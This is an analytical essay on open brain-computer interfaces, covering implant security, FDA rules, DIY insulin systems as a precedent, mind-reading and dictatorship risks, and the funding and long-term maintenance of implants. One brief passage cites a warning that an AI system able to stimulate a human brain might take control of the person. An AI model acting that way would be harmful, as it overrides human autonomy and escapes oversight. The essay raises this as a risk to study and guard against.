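In arguing for open BCIs, Vitalik Buterin claims that someone whose device is hacked could lose control of their movements. Whether this could happen depends on what the device does.

Noland Arbaugh uses his implant to move a cursor. An attacker could freeze the cursor or send it to the wrong place, and he would lose much of what he can do without help. But the cursor doesn't control his muscles, so an attacker couldn't move his body this way. The user of a NEO implant is more exposed because the implant controls a glove around their hand. If the glove opened at the wrong moment, they could spill a hot drink.

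Deep brain stimulators come closest to what Buterin describes. Many people with Parkinson's disease depend on them to control tremor and stiffness. An attacker could plausibly impair a patient's movement by switching the stimulator off or changing its settings. The tremor could return within minutes without stimulation, and badly chosen settings can make muscles contract.

Controlling a person's movements through an implant would be harder than disrupting a function. Schroder and colleagues reproduce a 2020 survey of eight implant designs, none of which had more than 32 stimulation channels. That is enough for disruption, but it seems far too few to produce a complicated movement such as walking across a room.

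### What the Yale team recommends

Schroder and colleagues want regulators to require most of the following:

- Makers deliver updates without surgery. The implant checks that nobody has altered an update, and returns to the previous version if the new one fails.
- Each login allows only what its user needs, so a nurse who reads the data can't change the stimulation. The patient can block any login.
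- Patients can turn off network connections and remove devices they no longer trust.
- The implant encrypts everything it sends out of the brain.
- Makers train their decoders to cope with deliberately misleading signals. If a decoder detects one, it asks the patient before acting.

Encryption uses power, and an implant that uses too much power can heat the surrounding tissue. Of the eight designs in the 2020 survey, only HALO encrypted its data. Schroder and colleagues call the other seven leading products on the market, but most were experimental, and the survey is too old to describe the implants people have today. HALO, designed by the engineers who did the survey, encrypted its data without exceeding the safe limit on power, so makers can't simply claim that encryption is impossible.

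The patient's controls are harder to design. Someone who operates every device through an implant would have to use the implant to turn off its own connection, and might then need a carer or a physical switch to turn it back on. Doctors may also need to adjust the stimulation of an unconscious patient who can't log in. An emergency login would let them do so, but it would be another credential that attackers could steal.

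A closed company could adopt all of these measures. Publishing the code would let outsiders confirm that it had and look for ways the maker itself might misuse the device. Schroder and colleagues say much less about that threat because their model mainly covers intruders.

### What the FDA requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States and puts brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in its highest risk class. It issued cybersecurity guidance in October 2014, but companies did not have to follow it. Schroder and colleagues report that many devices reached the market without basic protection before a 2022 law required manufacturers to provide cybersecurity information.

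Anyone who applies to sell a new connected device must now submit

- a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure;
- evidence that the design is reasonably secure;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the device's components, including any open source ones.

The maker also has to supply patches. That would have helped owners of many older devices whose software nobody can update.

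The rules apply when a company seeks to market a device, so they don't directly cover implants in trials, which almost all BCI users have. The law also doesn't require the maker to publish its bill of materials. If researchers find a serious flaw in a common component, the FDA may be able to tell which implants contain it, but patients have to ask.

European law puts medical BCIs in its highest risk class, but allows a lower class for devices that only monitor the body and can't influence the brain.

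### What publication offers at each layer

OpenBCI sells electronics for recording brain activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp, and has published the designs and software of its best-known boards. In July 2026, Zoe Steine-Hanson of OpenBCI joined a panel with Christoph Guger of g.tec, which makes brain-computer interfaces for research and medicine. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, which organised the panel, both argued that some layers of the technology should be more open than others. They said open hardware and software had helped medical research and workshops with thousands of participants. Some firmware and medical devices stay closed for safety, partly because of rules on electromagnetic interference.

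Open designs for electrodes and circuits let researchers compare materials and build on each other's work. They add very little to a patient's security, since few attackers would target the electrodes.

If an implant's firmware is published, outsiders can check what the implant records, when it transmits and which commands it accepts. With a reproducible build, they can also check whether the installed program matches the published code, provided the implant accurately reports what it is running. Concern about interference is a good reason to stop users from changing how the radio works, but a poor reason to hide the code, because a maker can publish firmware and still have the implant accept only signed versions.

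Harry Halpin of the privacy company Nym Technologies told the panel that open standards are crucial for devices from different makers to work together. Open standards are also good for security. If the neurostimulator that Marin studied had used a public radio protocol, researchers would probably have noticed the missing encryption before surgeons implanted the device.

A hospital can measure how often an implant's decoder makes mistakes and whether an update has made it worse. If it has the weights, it can retrain the decoder as the patient's signals change. Opening the decoder helps patients more than opening any other part of the implant, because the decoder determines what they appear to say.

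Patients can replace applications such as a keyboard or speech program without touching anything inside their body. A bad choice is usually easy to reverse, so makers have little excuse for restricting which applications patients use.

OpenBCI is good evidence that a company can sell open brain-recording equipment. It is weaker evidence about implants, because someone whose scalp electrodes malfunction can take them off.

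### Public code and private recordings

Publishing an implant's firmware reveals nothing about any particular patient, because every copy can be the same. A brain recording is specific to one patient. The maker can replace a stolen radio key, but the patient can't change their brain to make a stolen recording useless. A recording that looks harmless today may also reveal more in ten years if decoders improve.

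Researchers have already extracted information that people didn't choose to share. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed pictures to volunteers wearing cheap consumer headsets and recorded how their brains responded. The responses helped the researchers guess information such as the volunteers' banks and digits of their PINs, with roughly 15% to 40% less uncertainty than random guessing.

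In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that four people with electrodes in their motor cortex only imagined saying. The system could sometimes detect numbers that participants were silently counting, though nobody had asked them to communicate the numbers. The researchers also tested a defence in which the decoder ignored inner speech until the participant imagined an unlocking phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

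That lock shows why code and data need different treatment. A patient would want outsiders to examine the decoder and try to get past the lock, which they can do using test recordings from volunteers, without seeing any of the patient's thoughts.

The weights of a personal decoder are harder to classify. They are software, but training adapts them to one person's signals, and they might reveal something about those signals. It is probably safest to publish the code and a general decoder, and leave the personal version with the patient.

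According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, the panel agreed that current BCIs can't literally read minds. It worried that companies could combine neural data with machine learning to predict and manipulate behaviour, and that insurers, employers or governments might misuse the results. But large collections of recordings could help doctors predict dementia, and a complete ban on sharing them would make that harder.

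The panel trusted encryption and genuine consent more than corporate promises. Halpin drew warnings from the history of the web, where sites widely ignored Do Not Track, a setting that asked them not to track users, and where European privacy law left people so tired of consent requests that they click without reading. He wanted to encrypt metadata as well, because an implant's connection times could show when its owner sleeps, even if nobody can read the signals.

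### What certification lets a patient change

A regulator approves a device using evidence about a particular version. If a patient installs another decoder, that evidence may no longer apply, even if the new decoder is better. The FDA can approve some changes in advance, so a maker might get permission to retrain a decoder within tested limits. This helps makers keep a device up to date, but it doesn't give patients the freedom to change the software that Richard Stallman wanted for users.

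A free licence can therefore allow a change that invalidates the device's certification. People with type 1 diabetes have faced this conflict for more than a decade, and their experience is the closest medical precedent for an open implant.

### Insulin systems that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little or too much insulin can be fatal. An automated system uses readings from a glucose sensor and an algorithm to set the dose that an insulin pump delivers. In the early 2010s, patients and parents who were tired of waiting for manufacturers began writing and publishing their own algorithms.

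MedTech Dive reports that a software engineer, Nate Racklyeft, developed one of these systems, an iPhone app called Loop. According to *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance*, users have to build the app from the code themselves. Loop predicts a person's glucose by combining the expected rise from food with the expected fall from insulin. It then corrects the prediction using the recent glucose trend and its own past errors.

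#### A useful security flaw

Loop's first users needed older Medtronic pumps because these accepted commands from a home-built system. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled several old models because a stranger nearby could connect to one and change its settings. ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019) reported that about 4,000 US patients might be affected and that Medtronic could not update the pumps.

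It was very likely the same weakness that had let patients run their own software. Closing it protected them from strangers but also stopped them from running that software. A pump that accepted commands only from devices its owner had approved would have avoided this tradeoff, and an implant could work the same way.

#### The CREATE trial

The best evidence on safety comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 44 people to an open source system and 53 to a control group. The system was a modified version of AndroidAPS, which runs on an Android phone. The control group had a sensor and a pump but no automated dosing. About half the participants were children aged 7 to 15.

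The researchers measured how much of the time each person's glucose stayed within the target range during the last two weeks of a 24-week trial.

| | Open source system | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range at the start | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Time in range at the end | 71.2% | 54.5% |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin | 0 | 0 |
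| Withdrawals because of connection problems | 2 | not reported |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from 9.2 to 18.8 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The safety result is less conclusive because the trial followed only 44 people for 24 weeks, or about 20 patient-years. Even if the system caused one severe episode in every 20 patient-years, the researchers would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Xiang and Liblik add in *Open-source automated insulin delivery is effective in management of type 1 diabetes* that participants needed at least six months' experience with a pump and that the trial under-represented poorer patients.

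Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, had followed a larger group, 558 people who started using Loop on their own or with the community's help. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. They had 51 episodes of severe low blood sugar, one of which the researchers attributed to Loop. The study had no control group, and people who build their own medical software are probably unusually careful.

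CREATE also doesn't show that open systems are better than proprietary ones, because the control group had no automated dosing. Studies that compare the two find little difference in blood sugar control, which is impressive for a project that patients started. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, reviewed the records of young Canadians and found similar results with open source systems and a commercial one. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, reached a similar conclusion about a four-week trial with 20 adults.

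#### An overdose

The open systems have been linked to harm. In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised devices after one person received an insulin overdose and needed medical attention. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reports that the patient had an approved sensor but used an unauthorised device and algorithm to turn its signal into a glucose reading, and an unauthorised system to decide the insulin dose.

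The FDA was concerned that combining parts creates untested risks, even when each part works well by itself. An implant could fail in the same way. If a patient replaced the decoder in a stimulating BCI, firmware that works correctly might deliver the wrong pulse because it acted on a wrong reading from the new decoder.

#### From patients' code to an approved product

Tidepool, a non-profit founded by the father of a girl with diabetes, hired some of Loop's developers in 2018, added the controls that medical regulation requires, and applied to the FDA for clearance in 2020. The agency cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people aged six and over, but only on prescription, according to ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023).

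Braune, Hussain and Lal (2023), in *The First Regulatory Clearance of an Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*, contrast open-source algorithms, which anyone can study in full, with commercial ones that remain trade secrets even though they make life-and-death decisions. The clearance shows that a regulator can accept code that began in a community, but it doesn't extend to every later fork. People can still build a different algorithm, but without the FDA's approval.

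MedTech Dive reports that no available pump could connect to the app when it was cleared, so patients still couldn't use it, and that two pump makers had dropped out as launch partners. Tidepool now licenses the software to other companies, most recently Sequel Med Tech, which sells it as twiist Loop. An open decoder could have the same problem, because patients can't use it unless their implants allow it to connect.

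### Where the comparison with insulin fails

A person who distrusts an insulin algorithm can disconnect the pump and inject insulin by hand. Removing a brain implant takes another operation, and a patient who speaks through one may have no good alternative. In a review of implant safety, Tu (2026) lists harms reported in published studies, including the loss of functions that participants depend on, as well as wound and neurological complications from surgery.

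An insulin system's performance is also much easier to measure. A sensor reports the glucose level every few minutes, and doctors agree on a safe range. A speech decoder's mistakes are visible on the screen, but a slight change in mood or judgement caused by a stimulator might go unnoticed, particularly by the patient.

Experience with implanted BCIs also accumulates far more slowly. The 558 Loop users gave researchers about 280 patient-years of data in six months. A similar study of 150 people with implanted BCIs would take almost two years to collect as much, even if they all had the same device. In practice they have several different devices, and Tu warns against treating any of the designs as generally safe.

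The comparison therefore works best for software outside the body in a system that only records. A patient could try a community's decoder for a week, see what mistakes it makes and return to the approved one. The comparison works badly for firmware and stimulation, where an error could injure someone before they could switch back. Patients should be able to read that code too, but there are good reasons to require a regulator's approval before they change it.

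### The case against reading minds at all

Everything so far assumes that the person wearing a device wants it. Some critics would rather nobody developed devices that can read thoughts, open or closed, because they expect dictators to benefit most.

They argue that a dictatorship can punish only a limited number of opponents at a time, so it is in danger when many people discover that they all dislike it and act together. A device that detects disloyalty would let the regime find doubters before they found each other. The regime could start with generals and officials, who might wear a headband to control their computers at work and have to pass occasional loyalty tests. Soldiers who would refuse to fire on a crowd, or clerks who let refugees through with forged papers, could no longer hide their sympathies.

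A company might benefit from the same device, but much less, because people who enjoy working together have little need to check each other's minds for disloyalty. The critics add that no company can keep the technology to itself, because its staff will leave and others will copy its methods and datasets.

Making the software open doesn't resolve this objection. A free licence gives rights to whoever runs the software, which here is the police or the employer, so the person wearing the headband can't modify it. Publishing the decoder would save the regime some work, although a powerful state could probably build its own eventually.

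The technology's limits protect people today. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories that people heard or imagined while lying in a brain scanner, but they needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person. A decoder trained on somebody else worked barely better than chance, and participants could defeat their own decoder by counting or naming animals in their heads. A speech implant also needs its user's help with training. Kunz's results suggest that these limits may weaken, and a regime would be willing to punish anyone who didn't cooperate.

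A more hopeful reply is that citizens could use mind-reading on the powerful and test whether candidates for office were honest. This seems optimistic, because leaders would help decide who had to take the test, and could refuse on grounds of national security or tamper with the device. A society that could force its rulers to submit would probably have less need of the technology than most.

Others expect somebody to invent the technology regardless, and would prefer it to appear publicly so that people have time to pass laws against its abuse. This is the best argument for openness here. It supports publishing what such devices can do and how to defeat them, but it doesn't require publishing a ready-made decoder or the data to train one.

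#### Permanent dictatorship

A stronger worry is that BCIs could make a dictatorship last indefinitely. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* cites a 2020 essay on BCIs as a risk factor for stable, worldwide totalitarian rule. Past dictatorships have ended through revolts, quarrels among the elite, or pressure from other countries. Reading minds would help a ruler prevent revolts and elite quarrels, and brain stimulation might go further by making people content or loyal. A world government would also face no pressure from other countries.

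This would require devices that work on almost everyone, including people who resist. Current implants need surgery and cover a tiny part of the brain, so the scenario is remote. It still matters to anyone deciding what to work on, because nobody could easily correct the mistake afterwards.

niplav's main subject is Elon Musk's hope that Neuralink will help people keep up with advanced AI. He doubts it, because a faster connection gives people only a fixed advantage that a stronger AI soon cancels. He also warns that an AI system able to stimulate a human brain might take control of the person. Restricting it to reading would prevent that. It would do nothing about surveillance, so no single design limit deals with both dangers.

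### Better brain data and the spread of advanced AI

Michael Bain and Allan McCay connect open neurotechnology with the control of AI through an idea they proposed in a 2024 paper, the "neural democratisation of AI". McCay (2026) summarises it in an abstract written with Bain and Avinash Singh. In their account, better devices produce more brain data, which help neuroscientists build better models of the brain. AI developers then copy the brain's methods and need less data and energy for training. More companies and countries can therefore build leading models, so regulators have many more developers to watch.

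If this happened, it would undermine the compromise in which people keep full control of their own computers while regulators monitor the few data centres able to train dangerous models. Each public collection of brain recordings would then have a small downside unrelated to patients' privacy.

The argument depends on every step, and the link from brain data to better AI is the weakest. The Neuralink design in the 2020 survey had 3,072 recording channels, while a human brain has around 86 billion neurons. Even if each channel recorded a separate neuron, the device would cover only about one neuron in 28 million. AI has also advanced very quickly without such data. McCay et al. call it an open question whether neurotechnology will fundamentally advance AI, though they cite work that used brain waves to improve a language model's attention mechanism. They also mention that AI modelled on the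 brain might be safer.

This is currently a poor reason to withhold a speech decoder. It would be a better one if researchers showed that implant data made training substantially cheaper.

### Choosing which devices to build first

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2002 that people who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Supporters of differential neurotechnology development apply this idea by trying to get the most beneficial brain devices, and those that reduce risk, built before the others. Their proposals include forecasting which devices matter most, sharing research software, helping trials find patients, and funding companies to build the safer devices.

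They may have time to influence the order. Deep brain stimulation took about 40 years to go from the first human implants to routine use, and the same supporters suggest 30 years as a reasonable average for neurotechnology. Regulation and the need for surgery slow the field, which frustrates patients but gives other people time to prepare.

Funders can partly answer critics of mind-reading by supporting speech implants, encryption and safeguards against unwanted decoding of inner speech now, and by not funding cheap headbands that could detect lies without the wearer's help. Such a headband would suit a secret police force much better than a speech implant for a paralysed person, which requires an operation and weeks of cooperation.

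However, the two kinds of device share some of their science, so better methods for decoding attempted speech may also help somebody decode thoughts that a person meant to keep private. The safe order is still possible, because scalp recordings are much weaker than signals from an implant, and a method that works on one may fail on the other. But funders have to judge each project by what else it makes possible, and they will sometimes get this wrong.

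Differential development also conflicts with open source in one respect. Its supporters have suggested a patent pool, in which inventors license their patents together. Such a pool could refuse licences for interrogation or the monitoring of employees. An open-source licence can't do that, because it has to let people run the software for any purpose. The patents would bind companies that want to sell in Europe or the United States, though a dictator would ignore them.

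Developers could still publish most of what a patient needs. The firmware, the encryption and the lock on inner speech protect the patient and are of little use to an interrogator. Large sets of inner speech recordings are much more useful for building a mind-reading device, and they are also the data patients have most reason to keep private.

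## Who pays for the work and who maintains it

Funders who get safer brain devices built first also need someone to maintain them. A person who receives a speech implant at 40 might live with it for 40 years. During that time, someone has to replace worn-out parts, retrain the decoder and fix security flaws. Publishing the design lets more people do this work, but it doesn't provide the money to pay them.

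### Investors leave before patients do

A venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years. Its managers buy shares in young companies and have to return the proceeds to the fund's backers before it closes. Most of the companies fail, so the managers look for a few that could grow enormously. They also need an exit, which means selling a company or listing it on a stock exchange.

Critics of venture funding say that an implant maker's obligations keep growing just when its investors want to sell. Suppose a company sells 1,000 implants a year for five years, each implant lasts 20 years, and support costs $3,000 per patient per year. The company owes its 5,000 patients $300 million of support, the last of it due almost two decades after the final sale. None of that spending attracts new customers, so a buyer of the company who wants growth has a reason to cut it.

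Nobody knows how long today's implants will last, but some have already lasted most of a venture fund's lifetime. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) describes a study of 20 implants in 14 participants in BrainGate, a group of academic trials. The implants recorded from neurons for up to 7.3 years. On average, 35.6% of an implant's electrodes detected individual neurons, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period. But three of the 20 implants lost much of their signal in the first year, and the study was not independent, since the researchers belong to the BrainGate team.

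### The Argus II

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera in the user's glasses sent images to a processor on their belt, and 60 electrodes on the retina stimulated the surviving nerve cells. Users saw patterns of light and dark. In a trial of 30 patients, 96% improved at locating objects, but only 23% improved at judging the direction of stripes, according to *Visual Neurorestoration*.

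European regulators approved Second Sight's device in 2011. The FDA followed in 2013, under an exemption for rare conditions that requires proof of safety but only a probable benefit. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) reports that Second Sight hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years of approval. Nearly a decade later, it had reached about 350.

| | Total | Per user |
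|---|---|---|
| Investments and grants over two decades | nearly $300 million | about $860,000 |
| Revenue | about $32 million | about $91,000 |

Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, agreed to pay $150,000 for the device, but surgery and rehabilitation added $350,000. Few surgeons knew the procedure, and some delayed further operations until they were sure of payment.

Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019. In March 2020 it announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, and it stopped offering upgrades, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*. It also paused technical support that year. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that Ross Doerr, a user, said the company did not contact any patients after its financial difficulties.

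Users could keep using their implants until something broke, and then had little hope of a repair. Science Friday recounts how Barbara Campbell, after four years with her implant, heard three beeps in a New York subway station and lost her artificial vision. Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user whose system failed in late 2020, got it working again with spare parts he found by asking doctors and other patients. A dead implant can also interfere with MRI scans, and removing it may be painful or expensive, according to Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business* (2022).

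The company later merged with a drug-delivery firm. Its successor, Cortigent, is developing Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain's visual area directly.

The Argus II only partly supports the criticism of venture funding. Its backers were patient enough to fund it for two decades, and Powell and Zhou blame the failure mainly on the small number of suitable patients and the high costs. A charity selling the same device would have faced the same problem. But Second Sight could have stopped differently, by setting money aside for repairs or giving its designs to someone willing to make the device.

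### Losing an implant that still works

Argus II users were left with hardware that nobody would repair. Rita Leggett wanted to keep her epilepsy implant, but its maker went bankrupt two years after her operation. Entrevue reports that medical ethicists described its removal as a possible violation of her fundamental rights. Plans for a maker's failure therefore have to cover both patients who want the device removed and patients who want to keep it.

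Public and academic money can also run out. In 2014, Ian Burkhart, who is paralysed from the chest down, received an implant that let him move his hand during laboratory sessions. He was supposed to keep it for 12 to 18 months, but the trial went so well that the team extended it year by year.

According to MIT Technology Review's *How it feels to have a life-changing brain implant removed* (2023), the team behind Burkhart's brain implant began to struggle for funding after about five years. The money it did find lasted only six to eight months, compared with ten years for a venture fund. The researchers once told Burkhart to have the implant taken out and promised to put it back when they had more money, which would have meant two more brain operations. He kept it until an infection forced its removal in 2021.

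### What people with implants ask for

Burkhart later founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition. Its *OUR BCI* (2026), published on 10 November, gives recommendations in 13 areas, from information about trials to care after they end.

Few people wrote the document. It names four leads with experience of implant trials, including Burkhart, and two Canadian academics who organised the discussions. Minfin's *«Взула і забула»* (2026) says six members of the coalition took part. Those six may still be around 4% of everyone with an implanted BCI. A greater weakness than the group's size is that people who spend a year in online meetings about research ethics may want different things from those who don't.

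| Subject | Recommendation | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreements | Keep them narrow, and never stop participants from talking to doctors, lawyers, regulators or ethics committees, or from reporting safety problems | How to penalise a sponsor that breaks the rule |
| Maintenance | Decide in advance who will maintain the implant, who will pay, and what happens if the trial ends early | How long the "reasonable period" of maintenance should be |
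| Removal | Give participants time to prepare, and set aside a fund to pay for the operation | How large the fund should be and who should hold it |

The coalition accepts that an agreement may protect trade secrets and unpublished results. Burkhart says strict agreements are uncommon in these trials, so this recommendation mostly guards against a future problem.

The need for maintenance is already common. Minfin cites an international survey of professionals who had worked on neural implant trials. In two-thirds of the completed trials, every participant still had the implant. The research team most often took responsibility for further support, universities and sponsors less often. A removal fund alone would not help participants who keep their implants. *OUR BCI* is voluntary, but its authors want a binding code of practice that ethics boards, funders and regulators can enforce. RAND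 also recommends making someone accountable for a device throughout its life, and finds that no current regulatory framework neatly covers this.

Galen Buckwalter, another of the document's leads, had a dispute with university researchers over his own brain recordings. Antena 3's *Ale cui sunt gândurile tale?*, which relays a New York Times report, says surgeons implanted six chips in his brain in January 2024 for a study run by Caltech and the University of Southern California. He and a doctoral student wrote a program that turned his neurons' activity into sound. Buckwalter, who plays in a punk band, wanted to use the recordings in a song, but a senior researcher refused to let him.

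The university later sent him a consent form saying that the data would no longer belong to him. The trial's rules required another operation to remove the chips if he left. The researcher in charge declined to discuss individual participants. Universities can evidently control a patient's data as tightly as companies do.

### What investors' money buys

Testing an implant before it goes on sale is expensive. At the Argus II's prices, a pivotal trial with 50 people would cost about $25 million for devices, surgery and rehabilitation alone. This estimate is rough, because trials differ in length and a company's own costs are lower than its prices. In 2010 Josh Makower and colleagues surveyed American device companies and found that bringing a high-risk device from concept to market cost an average of $94 million. About $75 million of that was spent on stages linked to FDA requirements. Industry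 and venture capital associations supported the survey, so its figures may be too high.

The most advanced AI models are getting more expensive to train. Sam Altman said that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost over $100 million. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

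Private investors have been willing to pay bills of this size. Neuralink raised $650 million in a single round in 2025, and Swetlitz, Rai and Tong of Bloomberg put its valuation above $9.5 billion. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million to develop a brain interface that doesn't need an implant. Investors have put more than $2.75 billion into the main US companies in the field.

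A successful company can also be the most dependable source of maintenance. Medtronic has sold deep brain stimulators since the 1990s and still supports them, because the business makes money and doctors would stop buying from a company that abandoned its patients. Higher sales also spread the fixed cost of engineers and spare parts over more patients.

A company may not grow enough to justify a high valuation. Company documents seen by Bloomberg show that Neuralink wants to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031 and earn at least $1 billion annually, or roughly $50,000 per patient. Second Sight reached less than a fifth of its target. If Neuralink fell equally short, it would implant about 3,500 people a year and earn $175 million. That might be a decent medical business, but investors who paid for something much larger would be disappointed and might press the company to spend less on existing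 patients.

### How OpenAI closed

Advocates of open development often cite OpenAI as an example of how the need for money can make a project become less open. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015, announced $1 billion in pledges, and encouraged its researchers to publish their work. By its own account, the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations.

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI sold access to its next large model, GPT-3, without publishing the weights, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size either. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as profit. The original non-profit, now a foundation, kept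 control of the board and about 26% of the shares.

The simplest explanation for why OpenAI stopped publishing its main models is that donations couldn't cover the cost of computing, and investors expected the company to protect what they had paid for. The timing fits, since it stopped after the Microsoft deal, but there are at least three other explanations.

- The founders planned it. In January 2016, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. Elon Musk, then a major donor, agreed.
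- They feared misuse. In February 2019, a month before announcing the new company, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might use it to produce misleading text. GPT-2 was cheap to train by later standards, so cost doesn't explain this decision well.
- They wanted to stay ahead. The GPT-4 report gave both competition and safety as reasons for its silence.

Cost explains why OpenAI took investors better than it explains OpenAI's individual decisions to withhold work. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, long after it had taken on investors, and Moonshot publishes its Kimi models even though it also relies on investors. Meta's retreat from open release suggests that a company with plenty of money can also change its mind about openness.

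Anyone starting an open project can learn from OpenAI, whose openness depended on its leaders continuing to want it. The founders could have made promises that were harder to break, for example with a licence that obliged them to publish later versions. But they would then have needed funders who accepted that condition, and might have raised far less money.

### Usability and unpaid maintainers

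A reader of Richard Acton's essay on free software raised a different objection, that free projects do too little to make their programs easy to use. A complicated program becomes confusing unless somebody works to prevent it, and volunteers seldom enjoy that work. A project that earns its income from support may even benefit when users are confused. The reader thought the free image editor GIMP was as awkward as it had been a decade earlier, while Microsoft had invested heavily in making Office easier to use.

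Acton answered that businesses would pay to improve free programs if their staff relied on them, and more so if there were no proprietary alternative. He cited Red Hat, whose work on sound systems for cars was also improving sound on Linux computers. The reader replied that companies would improve the functions they needed, which might not help an ordinary user.

They also disagreed about Blender, a free 3D graphics program that the reader called awful to use. Its developers redesigned the interface in 2019, and the film *Flow*, made in Blender, won an Oscar in 2025. Free software can support demanding professional work, but the reader was right that someone has to pay for it. Companies such as Epic Games have helped pay for Blender's full-time staff.

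Ease of use matters more for an implant than for a drawing program. A carer with no technical training may have to start the system every morning, and a patient who cannot speak may be unable to explain what went wrong. The communities that built insulin systems had an advantage because their users could assemble an app and replace a sensor themselves, whereas many people who need a BCI can't use their hands.

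Maintenance is often unpaid as well. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays open source maintainers, 60% of maintainers were unpaid and 60% had quit or considered quitting. Tidelift's business depends on this problem, but other evidence is consistent with its findings. Before the Heartbleed bug was discovered in OpenSSL, the encryption library received only about $2,000 a year in donations, and the xz backdoor also began with an exhausted volunteer. After Heartbleed, a group of large technology companies pledged several million dollars to neglected projects and paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

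OpenSSL received this money because much of the internet relied on it. An implant with 200 users has no similar group of wealthy beneficiaries, so its maintainers need a regular income from the start.

### Other ways to pay for open development

Licences, grants and patents solve different parts of this problem, and none of them supplies money, legal responsibility and maintenance together.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who is liable for a faulty implant | Who maintains it |
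|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations and public grants | Donors or taxpayers | Usually the hospital, university or sponsor that runs the trial | The research team, until the grant ends |
| Focused research organisation | Donors or a government, for a fixed period | The organisation, or the company that takes over the device | Its staff, then whoever takes over |
| Patent pool | Companies that buy licences | Each manufacturer | Each manufacturer |
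| Copyleft licence | Anyone who chooses to develop the code | The company that puts the code in a device | Anyone willing, including competitors |
| Buterin's pledge | One donor | The recipients, if they make devices | The recipients, while the money lasts |
| Escrow | The manufacturer, in advance | A successor that the agreement names | The successor or a clinic |

#### Grants and research organisations

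Public funders are well placed to pay for things that every maker needs but none wants to finance alone. NSCEB (2026), a paper from the US national security commission on biotechnology, says that BCI researchers lack shared databases and so duplicate each other's work. It also discusses updating the rules under which insurers pay. Updating them could do more for maintenance than any research grant, because an insurer that agrees to pay for yearly support provides income for as long as the patient lives.

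A focused research organisation is a non-profit that works like a start-up. A full-time team pursues a single technical goal, usually for about five years, and nobody expects a financial return. This suits a secure radio protocol or verified firmware, which a team can finish and publish, but it is less suited to an implant, which patients are only beginning to use after five years. Team members may also move on to a company. Two of Merge Labs' founders came from Forest Neurotech, a focused research organisation that works on ultrasound devices.

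#### Patents and copyleft

Patents exist partly to pay for invention. Another reader of Acton's essay defended patents as a bargain in which society lets inventors charge for access for a limited time and gains more in the long run from what they produce. A patent pool keeps this bargain but saves a new manufacturer from negotiating with each patent owner. Supporters of differential neurotechnology development think setting one up would cost less than $100,000. A pool could require licensees to pay into a repair fund, though it would have to charge enough to fill the fund without driving manufacturers away.

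Copyleft licences let anyone change the code, but people who distribute a changed version must publish their changes under the same terms. Open Source For You's *Ethereum Co-Founder Warns Closed Systems Threaten Privacy* reports that Buterin wants more developers to use these licences. Under such a licence, a company could build on a community's decoder but could not turn it into a closed product. If the company failed, another could continue from its latest published version.

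Since 2007, the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License, has also required makers of many consumer products to supply whatever users need to install a modified program. This would give some patients the control that Acton wants, but for an implant it could conflict with safety certification. The licence may not work for AI models, because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights. It also doesn't specify who will do the maintenance.

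Nearly all free software licences disclaim responsibility for faults. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exempt free software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the same software into an implant is liable for the damage it causes. This division is sensible because volunteers can share code without risking ruin, and the patient can still claim from the business that chose to use it, although the claim is worth little if that business is bankrupt and uninsured.

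#### Buterin's pledge

In 2026 Buterin committed 16,384 units of the cryptocurrency ether, then worth about $45 million, to open and verifiable technology. He plans to spend it over several years on projects ranging from secure hardware and communication to personal health.

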